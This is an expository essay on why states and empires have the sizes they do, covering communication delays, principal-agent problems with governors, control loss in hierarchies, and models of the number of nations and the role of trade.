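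Buhaug (2010), in *Dude, Where's My Conflict?*, applies the gradient within states. A strong government should be able to suppress rebels near the capital, so civil wars should start farther from the capital when the government is stronger. Buhaug tests this prediction with data on where conflicts began and several measures of state and rebel strength. Separatism complicates any such test because separatist wars tend to start where the separatists live, however strong the government is.

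A laboratory experiment avoids this difficulty because the experimenter sets the costs. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* extends Boulding's theory to economies of scale in violence and reports an experiment that varied the fixed cost of entering a conflict. When the fixed cost was higher, exclusive territories became more likely, and the median player behaved much as the theory predicts.

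A simple contest shows why a fixed cost can have this effect. Suppose a place is worth 10, each side's chance of winning it equals its share of the force sent, and force costs the distant side three times as much as the near side. If each side sends the amount that is best for it, the distant side wins a quarter of the time and makes an average profit of about 0.6. An entry fee of 1 would exceed that profit, so the distant side would stay out and its rival would hold the place unopposed. A gradual loss of strength can therefore produce a sharp border. Real commanders have to guess these costs, however, and borders between them may be much less tidy than in a laboratory.

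### How far news and orders travel

For most of history, news and orders crossed an empire at about the speed of a horse or a ship. The electric telegraph separated the speed of messages from the speed of troops. Suppose that a report of a revolt takes 30 days to reach the capital and that troops take another 30 days to arrive. Help comes after 60 days. A telegraph cuts this to 30, but even instant communication cannot cut it further. If the empire can tolerate a delay of 60 days, the telegraph lets it hold land twice as far away. (Cesare Marchetti and Jesse Ausubel measure the reach of historical empires in travel times of this kind.)

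In *Under the Wire* (2003), the historian David Paull Nickles uses diplomatic crises from before and after the telegraph to study its effect on embassies. In June 1812 the British government announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions that were one of America's main grievances. Congress declared war two days later, long before the news could cross the Atlantic. Before the telegraph, envoys often had to act on their own judgement because their instructions were weeks old. Nickles argues that the telegraph gave foreign ministries more control over their envoys.

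The telegraph also left governments less time to calm down. In November 1861, when there was no working cable across the Atlantic, an American warship stopped the British steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys. The slow exchange of messages gave both governments time to back away from war, and may have helped to prevent one. Slow news may also have helped to start the War of 1812, but the case for this is weaker than it first appears. The United States kept fighting after it learned of the British concession because it still objected to the Royal Navy's practice of taking sailors from American ships.

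In 1878, Britain's colonies in southern Africa still had no telegraph cable to London. Sir Bartle Frere, the high commissioner there, was preparing for a war with the Zulu kingdom that the government at home did not want. The colonial secretary, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, wrote to the prime minister, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph", and added that he did not know whether he could with one. British troops invaded in January 1879, and a cable reached Durban at the end of that year, after the war was over. The letter is strong evidence that slow communication weakened London's control, but Hicks Beach was also unsure that Frere would obey, which faster messages could not guarantee.

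Fast messages can also be misunderstood. Hulme and Gartzke describe how distance makes it harder to understand events as well as to hear about them. In the Korean War, American forces pushed north without recognising the signs that China would intervene. The United States took nearly ten years to find Osama bin Laden, despite its satellites and large intelligence services.

### Many states on a map

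Boulding's line has only two powers. In 1996 Marc Artzrouni and John Komlos modelled a whole map of competing states in order to trace the borders of Europe from about AD 500 to 1800. In their model, area adds to a state's power and border length reduces it. Kuperman (2018), in *A model for the emergence of geopolitical division*, gives their formula as

P = A / (δ + e^(γF + β))

Here P is military power, A is now area and F is the length of the border. The other letters are positive constants, and γ sets how quickly power falls as the border lengthens. If we drop δ and β for simplicity, a square state with sides of length n has power n² · e^(−4γn). With γ at 0.05, its power is about 9 when the side is 5, 14 when it is 10, 11 when it is 15 and 7 when it is 20. Power is greatest when the side is 1/(2γ), or 10 in this case. Halving γ doubles that side and quadruples the area.

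The limit on a state's size depends on the model's assumption that the burden of a border grows exponentially with its length. If the burden grew only in proportion to length, a larger state would always be more powerful, because area grows faster than border length. The model does not explain why the burden should grow faster than the border. Distance is a plausible reason, and Kuperman adds it.

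He gives each state a fixed capital and replaces border length with a sum based on the distance from the capital to each point on the border. Coasts count for less because they are easier to defend. His simulation begins with 400 states, each a square of 3 by 3 cells, on a grid of 60 by 60 cells. Neighbours fight over territory, and the more powerful state is more likely to win. At one setting of the formula, a state with twice its rival's power wins about 82 per cent of the time.

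One state eventually takes the whole grid if chance alone decides the fights, but several survive if power decides them. Their number then stays constant for at least 50,000 steps, though they keep fighting and shifting their borders. In the version without capitals, the number of survivors is proportional to γ², as the arithmetic of the square state implies. Their sizes fluctuate widely, and some states can be six times as large as others. With capitals, the survivors are rounder, steadier and more equal in size.

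Kuperman also tries a version in which a state fights less well when the disputed stretch of border is far from its capital. The surviving states then have capitals closer to their centres. He suggests that this selection explains why most capitals in Eurasia lie far from borders and coasts, since states with badly placed capitals would have tended to disappear. But rulers can also move a capital, and in the simulation they never do. A simulated state also cannot split and shrinks only when a neighbour takes its land, so the model cannot explain the break-up of large empires that Elvin asked about.

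### Why remote states may be larger

Distance can also make states larger. *A Linear Model of Geopolitics* (Li and Zhang, 2026) treats the world as a line from −1 to 1, where distance raises the cost of trade and has nothing to do with armies. Each place on the line makes its own product and buys everyone else's. Trade inside a state costs nothing extra, but foreign goods become more expensive with every unit of distance beyond the border. Local lords draw the borders, and each bears a governance cost that rises with the size of his state.

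Take a state to the right of the centre whose inner border lies at distance b from it. The state grows to the size S at which

τR^(σ−1) · (1 − b − S) = h

The right-hand side, h, is the governance cost of one more unit of size. The left-hand side is the gain from bringing that unit inside the border. It depends on τ, the trade cost per unit of distance; 1 − b − S, the length of foreign territory beyond the outer border; and R, the state's remoteness from the rest of the world. The constant σ, which is above one, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

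People in a remote state pay more for imports and can afford less, so they gain more from a larger home market. Unless trade costs are too low, states other than the central one are therefore larger the farther they are from the centre. If trade becomes cheaper and governance costs stay the same, states shrink because a large home market is worth less.

In Boulding's model, by contrast, cheaper transport lets the stronger state expand. Steamships can carry soldiers or cotton, so they could enlarge states through conquest or shrink them through trade. The military effect should be stronger where states take land by force, and the trade effect where regions can choose which state to join. In Li and Zhang's model, lords make this choice, and there are no armies. Russia and Canada are both large and fairly remote, as this model predicts, but much of their land is cold and thinly populated, which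 could explain their size without trade.

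## Governors, garrisons and the cost of delegation

Hicks Beach doubted that even a telegraph would let him control Frere, and fast messages solve only part of the problem. A ruler who can't be everywhere has to delegate some of his power, and a governor with enough troops to hold a province also has enough to rob it or make himself its king. Giving him fewer troops reduces that danger but makes it easier for a neighbour to take the province.

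Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The ruler is the principal, the governor is his agent, and the agency cost is what the ruler loses because the governor has aims and information of his own. The ruler may want revenue and quiet while the governor wants a fortune or a famous victory. The governor also knows things that the ruler doesn't. When a province sends less tax than last year, the ruler can't easily tell a bad harvest from theft. Differing aims or hidden information alone would do little harm, but together they produce moral hazard, the temptation to misuse a power when somebody else bears the consequences.

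Delegation also causes problems even when governors are loyal. An honest governor can misunderstand an order, and a ruler has limited time to read reports.

Corruption does not always hurt the ruler. Dragu and Przeworski, in *Preventive Repression*, distinguish security agents who use political influence to cut into the ruler's gains from those who enrich themselves without reducing his gains. Myerson (2021), in *Local agency costs of political centralization*, argues that a ruler may even prefer to keep an official who diverts money from public services, so long as the official passes some of it up. The subjects bear the loss, and the ruler starts to care about their services only when the subjects cut back the investments he taxes.

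### How orders fade on the way down

The economist Oliver Williamson studied how orders and reports change as they pass through many people. He used an example from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the final drawing was a recognisable cat.

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, assumed that each layer of a firm carries out a fraction α of what the layer above it intends. The layer m levels below the top therefore carries out α^m of the original intention. If α is 0.9, the first layer below a ruler carries out 90 per cent of what the ruler wants, the second 81 per cent and the sixth 53 per cent.

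Growth adds layers because one superior can supervise only so many people. Suppose that everyone in an empire's bureaucracy supervises s subordinates, everyone earns w, and only the bottom layer collects taxes. A collector who did exactly what the ruler intended would bring in P. The ruler's surplus is then

P·(αs)^m − w·(s + s² + … + s^m)

The table uses α = 0.9, s = 5, P = 2 and w = 1.

| Layers below the ruler | Tax collectors | Share of intentions carried out | Revenue | Pay | Surplus |
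|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 90% | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 25 | 81% | 41 | 30 | 11 |
| 3 | 125 | 73% | 182 | 155 | 27 |
| 4 | 625 | 66% | 820 | 780 | 40 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 59% | 3,691 | 3,905 | −214 |

Each collector costs about 1.25, counting his own pay and his share of his superiors' pay. He brings in 1.31 when there are four layers and 1.18 when there are five, so the ruler should stop at four. (Williamson also pays higher ranks more, which lowers the best number of layers.)

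This optimum is extremely sensitive to α. If α rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the best number of layers doubles to eight and the number of collectors grows from 625 to 390,625. Nobody can measure α that precisely for a historical bureaucracy, so the model explains why a limit might exist but gives little idea of where it is.

A ruler could try to avoid the loss by giving each superior more subordinates. With 25 each, two layers are enough for 625 collectors, who then carry out 81 per cent of his intentions instead of 66. But busier superiors watch each subordinate less closely. If α falls to 0.7, the collectors carry out only 49 per cent, and the ruler loses money even though he pays fewer supervisors.

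Williamson's model assumes a loss at each layer without explaining it. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, surveys later attempts to explain the loss, and shirking by subordinates turns out not to be enough. In a 1978 model by Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz, superiors check on their subordinates at random. Subordinates keep working between checks because they don't know when the next one will come, so one supervisor can oversee several of them. A ruler can supervise his viceroys this way, the viceroys can supervise their governors, and so on down. Losses don't accumulate, and the hierarchy can grow without limit, provided that supervising one layer of workers is profitable enough to begin with. If people know exactly when they are being watched and work only then, the ruler's finite time again limits how large the hierarchy can grow.

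Calvo and Wellisz assume that supervisors report honestly. Mookherjee describes two models in which supervisors can collude with the people they inspect. Collusion limits an organisation's size in one model but not in the other, where inspectors' territories overlap.

So garbled messages seem a better foundation for Williamson's limit than lazy officials, but organisations can reduce garbling too. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates several ways to do this, including dual hierarchies. According to Canback's *Bureaucratic limits of firm size*, Williamson argued that economies of scale counteract the losses and that splitting a firm into divisions can moderate them. Many empires already had something like divisions. A province that owes the capital a fixed tax and otherwise runs itself needs few instructions, so there is little to garble. The model therefore applies best to a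 ruler who wants to manage the details.

### The price of a loyal governor

Suppose a governor can steal 20 at any time and get away with it. He will stay honest only if he expects at least 20 from staying in office. The economist Roger Myerson uses the term "moral-hazard rents" for the rewards that officials must expect for good behaviour.

These rewards work better when the ruler pays them late. Take a governor with a ten-year career who stays honest only while he has at least 20 in future rewards to lose, and ignore interest. If the ruler pays him a bonus of 2 a year, he has 20 to come at the start but only 18 after the first year, so he steals. If the ruler promises him 20 on retirement, he always has 20 to come and stays honest throughout. Hiring a new governor every year would require a reward of 20 each time, or 200 over the decade. Myerson (2024), in *Local Politics in Nations and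 Empires*, takes this argument from Gary Becker and George Stigler (1974). Late rewards also give the ruler a reason to promote from within, since he can pay an official what he already owes him by giving him a high office. If officials care about their children, the ruler can delay the reward further by promising the children good posts, which tends to turn his officials into a hereditary elite.

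But late rewards give the ruler a reason to cheat. Just before a governor retires, the ruler can save 20 by accusing him of theft, and a governor who expects this will steal first. Myerson argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) that, to be trusted, a leader must organise his supporters so that he would fall from power if he cheated them. A royal court can make this possible, because high officials meet there and word of a wrongful dismissal reaches the people whose trust the ruler needs. Governors in distant provinces can keep up the same connections by letter. This arrangement keeps governors loyal, but it requires the ruler to give his officials the means to remove him.

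Myerson (2015), in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy*, models a prince who has to deter both rebellion and hidden corruption. The prince does best to defer rewards up to the largest debt that people trust him to pay. Over time his high officials can become an entrenched aristocracy, seldom dismissed and with large claims on him. A governor who is certain to lose his post may as well rebel, so the prince should use a lottery to decide whether to dismiss a governor who does badly. Someone else has to watch the draw, because the prince could sell the vacant office, for up to 20 in the paper's example, and would be tempted to announce that the governor had lost.

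This suggests a limit on size that Williamson's model doesn't contain. If officials trust the ruler to pay a total of 100, he can employ five governors on these terms, but a sixth would doubt that he would be paid his 20. The limit needn't be fixed, because officials may trust a richer ruler to pay more.

Theft by governors also makes an empire smaller. In the earlier table of nine provinces, a ruler takes four without theft and may take a fifth. If governors keep 30 per cent of every province's yield, the fourth province brings him 4.9 but costs 5, so he stops at three and his surplus falls from 20 to about 10.

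### Friends in London

A ruler can appoint people he already trusts instead of buying loyalty. In theory this could work well, since he may know more about his friends' abilities and they may be less willing to let him down. It could also go badly if friends expect promotion however they perform.

In *The Costs of Patronage* (2018), the economist Guo Xu studied the British Colonial Office, which ran most of the empire outside India. Until 1930 the Secretary of State for the Colonies appointed governors at his own discretion. A reform then put appointments under an independent board, and Xu compared governors' careers and colonies' revenues before and after the change. Xu's 2017 draft covers 456 governors, 70 colonies and 37 Secretaries of State between 1854 and 1966. Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if they shared ancestors, were both aristocrats, had both gone to Eton,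 or had both gone to Oxford or Cambridge.

Ministers changed about every three years while governors served terms of six, so a governor could gain or lose a connection to the minister, such as being his cousin, during a single term. Xu could therefore compare the same governor's results with and without a connection, which rules out the possibility that well-connected men were better or worse at the job. Under patronage, governors earned about 10 per cent more while connected, because they got the better-paid colonies. In the same post, they raised about 4 per cent less revenue a year while connected, mainly because customs revenue fell, and they granted more exemptions from trade taxes. Both gaps disappeared after the reform.

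This is good evidence that favouritism weakened governors' incentives. The world economy also collapsed around 1930, but that hit connected and unconnected governors alike. A more serious worry is that old school ties may have begun to matter less around then, regardless of the reform. The 4 per cent figure also covers only the extra loss from a governor having a friend in London, not what an ordinary governor cost the empire compared with a perfectly faithful one.

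The ministers in Xu's study did not have to fear that a governor would march on the capital. Rulers who do fear this may give up more than 4 per cent for safety. Egorov and Sonin argue in *Dictators and Their Viziers* that a well-informed vizier is dangerous because he is better at judging potential plotters. Dictators, especially weak ones, therefore prefer mediocre but loyal subordinates.

### Rotation, divided power, tax farms and hostages

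Many rulers moved their governors from province to province. Myerson thinks they did this mainly to remind everyone that the province owed obedience to whoever the ruler appointed, not to a particular governor. The drawback is that governors stop caring about projects with slow returns. A canal that costs 10 and returns 3 a year isn't worth building for a governor who leaves in three years. The ruler could reward him later if his old province prospers, but its prosperity would also depend on the governors who succeed him.

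In Myerson's account, the gentry look after the long run because they stay. They are landowners with local roots and enough standing at court to complain about a governor. Ruling through them is cheap, since they keep order themselves and have a reason to invest, but they also keep part of the revenue. Myerson uses this to explain Machiavelli's observation that some kingdoms are easy to invade but hard to conquer. Strong local lords leave the centre too poor to defend its frontier well, then resist the invader to protect their own privileges. A ruler who tries to take back their share of the revenue may lose their loyalty. Spain increased the central government's share of colonial revenue after 1782, and research Myerson cites found that this gave local elites in Spanish America less reason to preserve the empire after France invaded Spain.

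Spain also divided power at the top by letting colonists appeal against a governor's decisions to an *audiencia*, a regional court of professional judges who acted as a group and could watch one another. This made it hard for any one man to build a kingdom of his own, but it may have made it easier for whole regions to secede. When the empire broke up, the new states generally followed the boundaries of the audiencias, and the towns where the judges had sat became capitals.

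Officials who are supposed to watch each other can instead collude and share the proceeds. A governor who would lose 10 if an inspector reported him will pay up to 10 for silence, so the ruler has to offer the inspector at least 10 for the report. Splitting an army between two commanders keeps either from rebelling alone, but leaves neither able to respond quickly to an invasion.

Under tax farming, the ruler sells the right to collect a tax and the buyer keeps what he collects, so the ruler doesn't need to know the amount. Suppose a province could yield 100. Salaried collectors steal 15 and their inspectors cost 10, leaving 75. If the best bid from a tax farmer is 80, the ruler should sell. Bids fall short of 100 because farmers want a profit and there may be few of them rich enough to compete. If better records cut theft to 10 and the cost of inspection to 5, salaried collectors bring in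 85 and the ruler should end the farm. England replaced its main tax farms with salaried officials in the later seventeenth century, while France kept its farms until the Revolution. The calculation leaves out the taxpayers, and a farmer with a short lease has a strong incentive to take as much from them as he can.

A ruler can discourage a governor from rebelling by holding his family hostage. The Tokugawa shoguns of Japan made provincial lords leave their wives and heirs in the capital. Spain had a milder version, since its senior administrators in America generally came from families rooted in Spain. A ruler can carry out the threat against the hostages only once, and doing so gives a rebelling governor a grievance and removes his reason to stop.

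### Land taken without orders

Theft and rebellion shrink an empire, but other kinds of disobedience can enlarge it. In *Inadvertent Expansion*, the political scientist Nicholas Anderson identified 258 occasions between 1816 and 2014 on which a great power took foreign territory by coercion and meant to keep it. In 55 of the 251 he could classify, or 22 per cent, people on the periphery planned and carried out the seizure without authorisation from the capital. These cases include Frere's war against the Zulus and the seizure of places as small as Tahiti in 1842 and as large as Manchuria in 1932. Anderson suspects that the true share is higher, because leaders who had lost control of their officers tended to hide it.

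Only 8 per cent of the seizures were unauthorised where the territory already had a telegraph station linked to the global network, against 38 per cent where it didn't. The telegraph spread over time and came later to remote places, so Anderson controlled for the year, the distance from the capital and several other things. A gap of 23 percentage points remained. This strongly supports the idea that poor communication loosens control, although ten of the 55 unauthorised seizures happened in places with a telegraph. The capital still relied on reports from officers on the frontier, and those officers could still ignore its replies. Thomas Robert Bugeaud, a French general in Algeria, recommended burning instructions unread.

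Capitals kept land they hadn't asked for partly because the cost of conquest had already been spent when the news arrived. Land that wasn't worth conquering, like the sixth province in the opening table, may still be worth keeping. Anderson adds pressure from politicians and the public at home, some of whom may profit from expansion, and concern for national honour. In 1850 the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur Basin for Russia, when a reply from Saint Petersburg took at least five months. Tsar Nicholas I said, "Where once the Russian flag has been raised, never shall it be lowered."

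People on the frontier understood this. When Cecil Rhodes set out to take what became Rhodesia in 1890, he recruited young men from influential families so that London would feel obliged to rescue them. A government could discourage such schemes by always handing the land back and punishing whoever took it. But once the land is conquered and the conqueror is popular, keeping both is usually easier. The threat of punishment is therefore hard to believe, like the rewards that Myerson's ruler promises to governors.

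Governments at home did sometimes refuse such acquisitions. Britain gave up the Transkei, in southern Africa, in 1835, because the land seemed worthless and the treatment of its people had caused revulsion. Anderson thinks the danger of a clash with another power mattered most. In his data, only 9 per cent of the acquisitions that carried this risk were unauthorised, compared with 32 per cent of the others. This result is weaker than the one for the telegraph, because it loses statistical significance when he allows for the many cases in sub-Saharan Africa. His data include only successful seizures, so they can't show how often governments refused.

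This 22 per cent of the expansion was not necessarily a mistake. Stamford Raffles acquired Singapore for Britain in 1819 without prior authorisation, and it became one of the great ports of the empire. An official on the frontier may know better than his government what a place is worth, but he is a poor judge of what it will cost, because he gets the glory or the promotion while the treasury pays for the garrison.

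## Public goods, differing populations and the number of nations

Even an empire whose governors obeyed every order would have to govern peoples who wanted different things. The heterogeneity cost is what these peoples lose by sharing one government. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, explains why this problem is particular to governments. People who prefer turkey sandwiches and people who prefer chicken can each buy what they like, but they cannot each have their own courts, official language and foreign policy.

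A larger state also makes government cheaper per person, because more people share the cost of public goods such as defence and law. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, add that large countries are harder to attack and that their regions can insure one another. When Catalonia has a worse recession than the rest of Spain, it receives money from the other regions, and when it does better, it sends money to them.

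If size had only advantages, one government for the whole world would be cheapest. Alesina and colleagues doubt that administrative costs keep most countries small, since the median country had only about 6 million people in 2000. They attribute the limit mainly to differences in what people want. Empires are large enough for both administrative costs and these differences to limit their size.

### The efficient number of nations

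The standard model comes from Alesina and Spolaore's *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). The world's people live evenly spaced along a line of length 1, and a person's position stands both for where he lives and for what he wants from a government. Each nation is a stretch of the line. It supplies one public good at a fixed cost k, which its residents share equally. In a nation of size s, the well-being of someone at distance l from the government is

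U = g(1 − al) + y − k/s

Here y is his income, g is the public good's value to someone whose preferences it matches exactly, and a is the rate at which that value falls with distance.

The best place for the government is the middle of the nation. Residents then live between 0 and s/2 away from it, so the average distance is s/4. With N equal nations, s is 1/N, and the average person's cost of distance and tax is

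ga/(4N) + kN

Adding a nation costs each person k and saves about ga/(4N²). The two are equal at the efficient number of nations:

N* = √(ga/4k)

If ga/k is 400, the efficient number is √100, or 10. The table sets k at 1 and ga at 400.

| Nations | Tax per person | Average cost of distance | Average total cost | Total cost at a border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
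| 14 | 14 | 7.1 | 21.1 | 28.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 30 |

Ten nations are best for the average person, but someone who lives at a border would be better off with fourteen. He pays the same tax as people in the capital, but the government suits him less.

### Why voters choose more

Under majority rule the government still ends up in the middle, because a majority would vote down any proposal to move it to one side. Alesina and Spolaore then look for national borders that would last if people could change them.

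In the first case, people at a border can choose which neighbouring nation to join. A person at the border of a nation of size s loses (ga/2)s because of distance and pays k/s in tax. If the nation grows slightly, his loss from distance rises by ga/2 per unit of size and his tax falls by k/s². If the tax saving is larger, a nation that gains a little land becomes more attractive to the people just across its new border, so they join too and the smaller neighbour keeps shrinking. Equal nations are therefore stable only if ga/2 exceeds k/s², which means that the number of nations, N, must be below √(ga/(2k)), or 14.1 in the example.

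They also let voters redraw the whole map with one nation more or one fewer, provided that a majority in every existing nation agrees. Going from N nations to N + 1 shortens the average distance by a quarter of the reduction in each nation's size. The median resident's distance falls by twice as much, half of that reduction, because the losses fall on a minority who lived near an old capital and now find themselves far from any. Since everyone's tax rises by k, the change passes if

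(ga/2) · [1/N − 1/(N + 1)] > k, or N(N + 1) < ga/2k

With ga/2k at 200, voters approve a move from 13 nations to 14, since 13 × 14 = 182 is below 200, but reject a move to 15, since 14 × 15 = 210 is above it. The democratic number is the largest whole number below √(ga/2k). *Coalitional Stability and Economic Efficiency* (Dahm 2002) confirms this in a restatement of the model. The four unnecessary governments raise the average person's cost from 20 to 21.1, an increase of only about 6 per cent.

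The result depends on the voting rule. Changes of territory often require more than a simple majority. In Spain, a region's independence would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers of parliament. Dahm shows that under a two-thirds rule the efficient number of nations is stable, but so are many other numbers. In the example, any number of equal nations from 6 to 14 would last, because a little over a third of the voters in one nation can block a change in either direction.

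Whether democracies have too many nations also depends on how people are spread along the line. Radax (2009), in *The Number And Size Of Nations Revisited*, recalculated the model by computer for many uneven distributions of people and found that democracies reliably have too many nations only when people are spread almost evenly. In one case, most people live close together at one end of the line. A planner would create three nations, but taxes per head are so low in the crowded nation that people across its border want to join it, and only two nations remain in equilibrium.

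The economist David Friedman raises a broader objection in an Independent Institute review of Alesina and Spolaore's later book, *The Size of Nations*. The model assumes that the loss from a badly fitting government grows in proportion to distance. If it grows faster, a few people at the edge may lose a lot without having the votes to leave. Suppose that splitting a nation of 100 people would cost everyone 2 in higher taxes and save ten of them 50 each. The gain totals 500 and the cost 200, but 90 people vote against the split and the nation stays too large. Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, finds that nations can also be too large when voters decide how much their government spends.

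The claim that democracy produces too many nations is therefore weak. The trade-off behind it holds up better, because none of these changes removes the advantage of sharing costs or the disadvantage of sharing a government with people who want different things.

### Rulers who need only some of their subjects

Emperors seldom let their subjects vote on borders. Alesina and Spolaore also consider rulers who seek only to extract as much revenue as they can, whom economists call Leviathans after Thomas Hobbes's book. To stay in power, such a ruler must keep a fraction δ of his subjects above some minimum level of well-being, and he can neglect everyone else.

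The cheapest supporters are the people nearest the government, whom its policies already suit. The farthest supporter he needs lives at a distance of δs/2. If everyone pays the same tax, the cost of distance to that person, gaδs/2, limits how much the ruler can charge. He also has to spend k/s per subject on government. The size that leaves rulers with the most revenue gives

N = √(gaδ/2k)

| Share of subjects a ruler must satisfy | Number of nations | Share of the world in each |
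|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 50% |
| 8% | 4 | 25% |
| 32% | 8 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 10 | 10% |
| 98% | 14 | 7% |

A ruler who needs the support of half his people builds a state of the efficient size, because the farthest supporter he needs lives at the average distance. A ruler who needs fewer supporters builds a state that is too large, because he takes account of only part of the heterogeneity cost his subjects bear. In this version of the model, the closest to an empire, differences between peoples limit the size of the state only to the extent that his subjects can make him take account of them, by rebelling, evading taxes or voting.

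The formula assumes that rulers divide the world in the way that maximises their combined revenue. Friedman proposed in 1977 that land tends to go to the ruler who can gain most from it. Without an assumption like this, a ruler's wish for more subjects would not be enough to predict how much land he gets, since his rivals want it too.

Friedman's review also questions whether dictators can ignore most of their people. If any discontented subject might kill the ruler, he must keep all of them above the minimum, so δ is 1 and dictatorships are as small as democracies. But assassins need access to the ruler, and many empires held unwilling provinces for centuries. δ was probably low for most emperors and rose when subjects acquired weapons, organisations or votes.

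Alesina and Spolaore conclude that democratisation leads to secession. This can happen even if nobody votes on borders, because a ruler who needs broader support may collect more from a small, uniform state than from a large, divided one. The great empires broke up during a century in which democracy spread, which fits this prediction, but they had also lost wars, and world trade was changing.

### Trade, economic unions and war

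A border divides markets as well as governments. Suppose that someone who had to do all his trade across borders would lose x. In a nation of size s, a share s of his trading partners are fellow citizens, so he loses only x(1 − s). Adding this to the average cost in the line model changes the efficient number of nations to

N = √[(ga/4 − x)/k]

With the earlier numbers, the number of nations is √(100 − x), which is 10 if crossing a border costs nothing and 8 if x is 36.

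Under this formula, globalisation can either break states up or enlarge them, because x depends on how much a border adds to the cost of each traded good and on how many goods people trade. *Economic integration and political disintegration* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2000) models openness as a fall in the cost of crossing borders. This lowers x, so small nations can prosper and the number of nations rises. Li and Zhang's lords, described earlier, choose smaller states for a similar reason when transport becomes cheaper. *Globalization and Political Structure* (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, 2016) instead treats globalisation as a rise in the share of goods that people can trade over long distances. Each border then interferes with more trade, so x rises and states grow.

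Countries can also remove borders by forming an economic union, which gives them common rules for trade and leaves each with its own language, schools and welfare system. This adds the expense of another layer of government. In the table, a union eliminates x but costs each person 50.

| Cost if all trade crossed borders (x) | Nations without a union | Average cost without a union | Average cost with a union and 10 nations |
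|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 36 | 8 | 52 | 70 |
| 51 | 7 | 65 | 70 |
| 64 | 6 | 76 | 70 |

As trade grows, states first merge from ten into seven. By the last row, they do better by forming an economic union than by merging further, and the world returns to ten nations. In a version of the model with war, Gancia and colleagues find an intermediate stage in which great powers build empires, which collapse once a world economic union makes them unnecessary.

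Gancia and colleagues count 125 sovereign states in 1820, 54 in 1914, 76 in 1949 and more than 190 today. In a later version, Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2017) put long-distance trade in 1820 at less than 5 per cent of world output and report that international trade grew more than fourfold over the next century. Trade grew again after 1950, but this time the number of states rose while countries joined bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the European Union.

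The years between the world wars are harder to explain with the theory that open markets favour small states, because trade collapsed and the number of states still increased. They fit the theory of Gancia and colleagues better, in which less trade gives countries less reason to merge. But the First World War had destroyed several empires, which alone could account for many of the new states. The counts are also uncertain. Gancia and colleagues acknowledge that the usual lists of states leave out many independent peoples of the nineteenth century, so they use a broader count.

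Causation can also run from size to trade. Small countries need foreign markets more and have a stronger interest in keeping them open. Etro shows that the world could therefore settle into either of two self-sustaining patterns, one with large, closed countries and one with small, open ones. Everyone would be better off in the second.

Danger favours large states, because more taxpayers can share the cost of an army. A safer world should then have more states, and this could make wars more frequent even if each dispute is less likely to end in one. If the number of nations rises from ten to fourteen, the number of pairs rises from 45 to 91. If the chance that a pair fights in a given decade also falls from 10 to 6 per cent, the expected number of wars still grows from 4.5 to about 5.5. Spolaore and Alesina (2005) argue that better-defined international property rights could have the same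 effect, since countries that feel secure have less reason to stay together. Peace may also save less money than expected. In *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, Alesina and Spolaore point out that defence can cost more per head in small countries with more neighbours to worry about.

### Tests of size and openness

A simple comparison of large and small countries shows little connection between size and wealth. Of the five most populous countries in 2000, only the United States was rich. Luxembourg, with fewer than 500,000 people, had the highest income per head, and Singapore, with 3 million, had the fastest growth in income per head from 1960 to 1990. Alesina and colleagues note that size alone explains little of the difference in growth between countries.

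The theory predicts that size matters mainly for countries that trade little. Spolaore reports that comparisons across countries support this, because size increases income and growth more in less open countries, and openness increases them more in small ones. These comparisons are better evidence than the success of Luxembourg or Singapore, each of which could have grown rich for other reasons. But they measure how well countries of a given size perform, so they are weaker evidence about whether trade changes borders.

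The evidence that large states provide public goods more cheaply is mixed. In *Openness, Country Size and the Government*, Alesina and Wacziarg (1997) find that smaller countries have larger public sectors relative to their economies, as expected if each taxpayer bears a larger share of the fixed costs. Friedman objects in a review that defence ought to be much cheaper per head in a large country, but the data show no statistically significant saving. They do show one in schooling, although even a small country has many schools and would gain little from having more. Friedman adds that people may buy more of a public good when it becomes cheaper, so spending is a poor measure of its cost.

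Heterogeneity is even harder to test, because borders may already have adjusted to it. Spolaore compares states to houses before central heating. Larger houses were harder to heat, so people in cold places built small ones, which may still have been colder than large houses in warm places. Similarly, people in very diverse regions may have formed small states that are still more divided than large states elsewhere. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that size reduces differences.

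Africa offers a partial way around this difficulty. As Petrov notes, most of its borders date from European colonial rule, and Europeans drew them without African representation, so they do not reflect Africans' choices about whom to live with. Spolaore cites research by Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou that found longer and more devastating civil wars among ethnic groups split by these borders. The finding shows that badly placed borders do harm, but not that smaller states would have been better, since a larger state could also have kept a divided group together.

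Local governments provide more cases, though moving between American counties is much easier than moving between countries. In a preliminary test, Etro found that local tax rates in the United States first rose and then fell as population density increased. Rates were also lower where the population was more racially fragmented, perhaps because people who disagree about a service are less willing to pay for it. Etro's equation explained only 18 per cent of the variation in tax rates.

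### Paying regions to stay

Regions that gain from a union could pay the others to remain in it. The 1995 version of *On the Number and Size of Nations* predicts too many countries only "without an appropriate redistributive scheme". Spolaore illustrates the problem with three equally populous regions: North, Centre and South. Suppose a government's fixed cost is 12 per person in a region on its own and 4 per person in a union. The union follows the Centre's wishes, which costs each person in the North and South another 10.

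Each northerner and southerner saves 8 in tax by staying in the union but loses 10, so both regions vote to leave and gain 2 per person. Each person in the Centre loses 8 from the break-up. Since the Centre loses more than the other two regions gain, it could keep the union together by paying 6.67 per person, which would give each northerner and southerner 3.33. Everyone would then be 1.33 better off than under independence.

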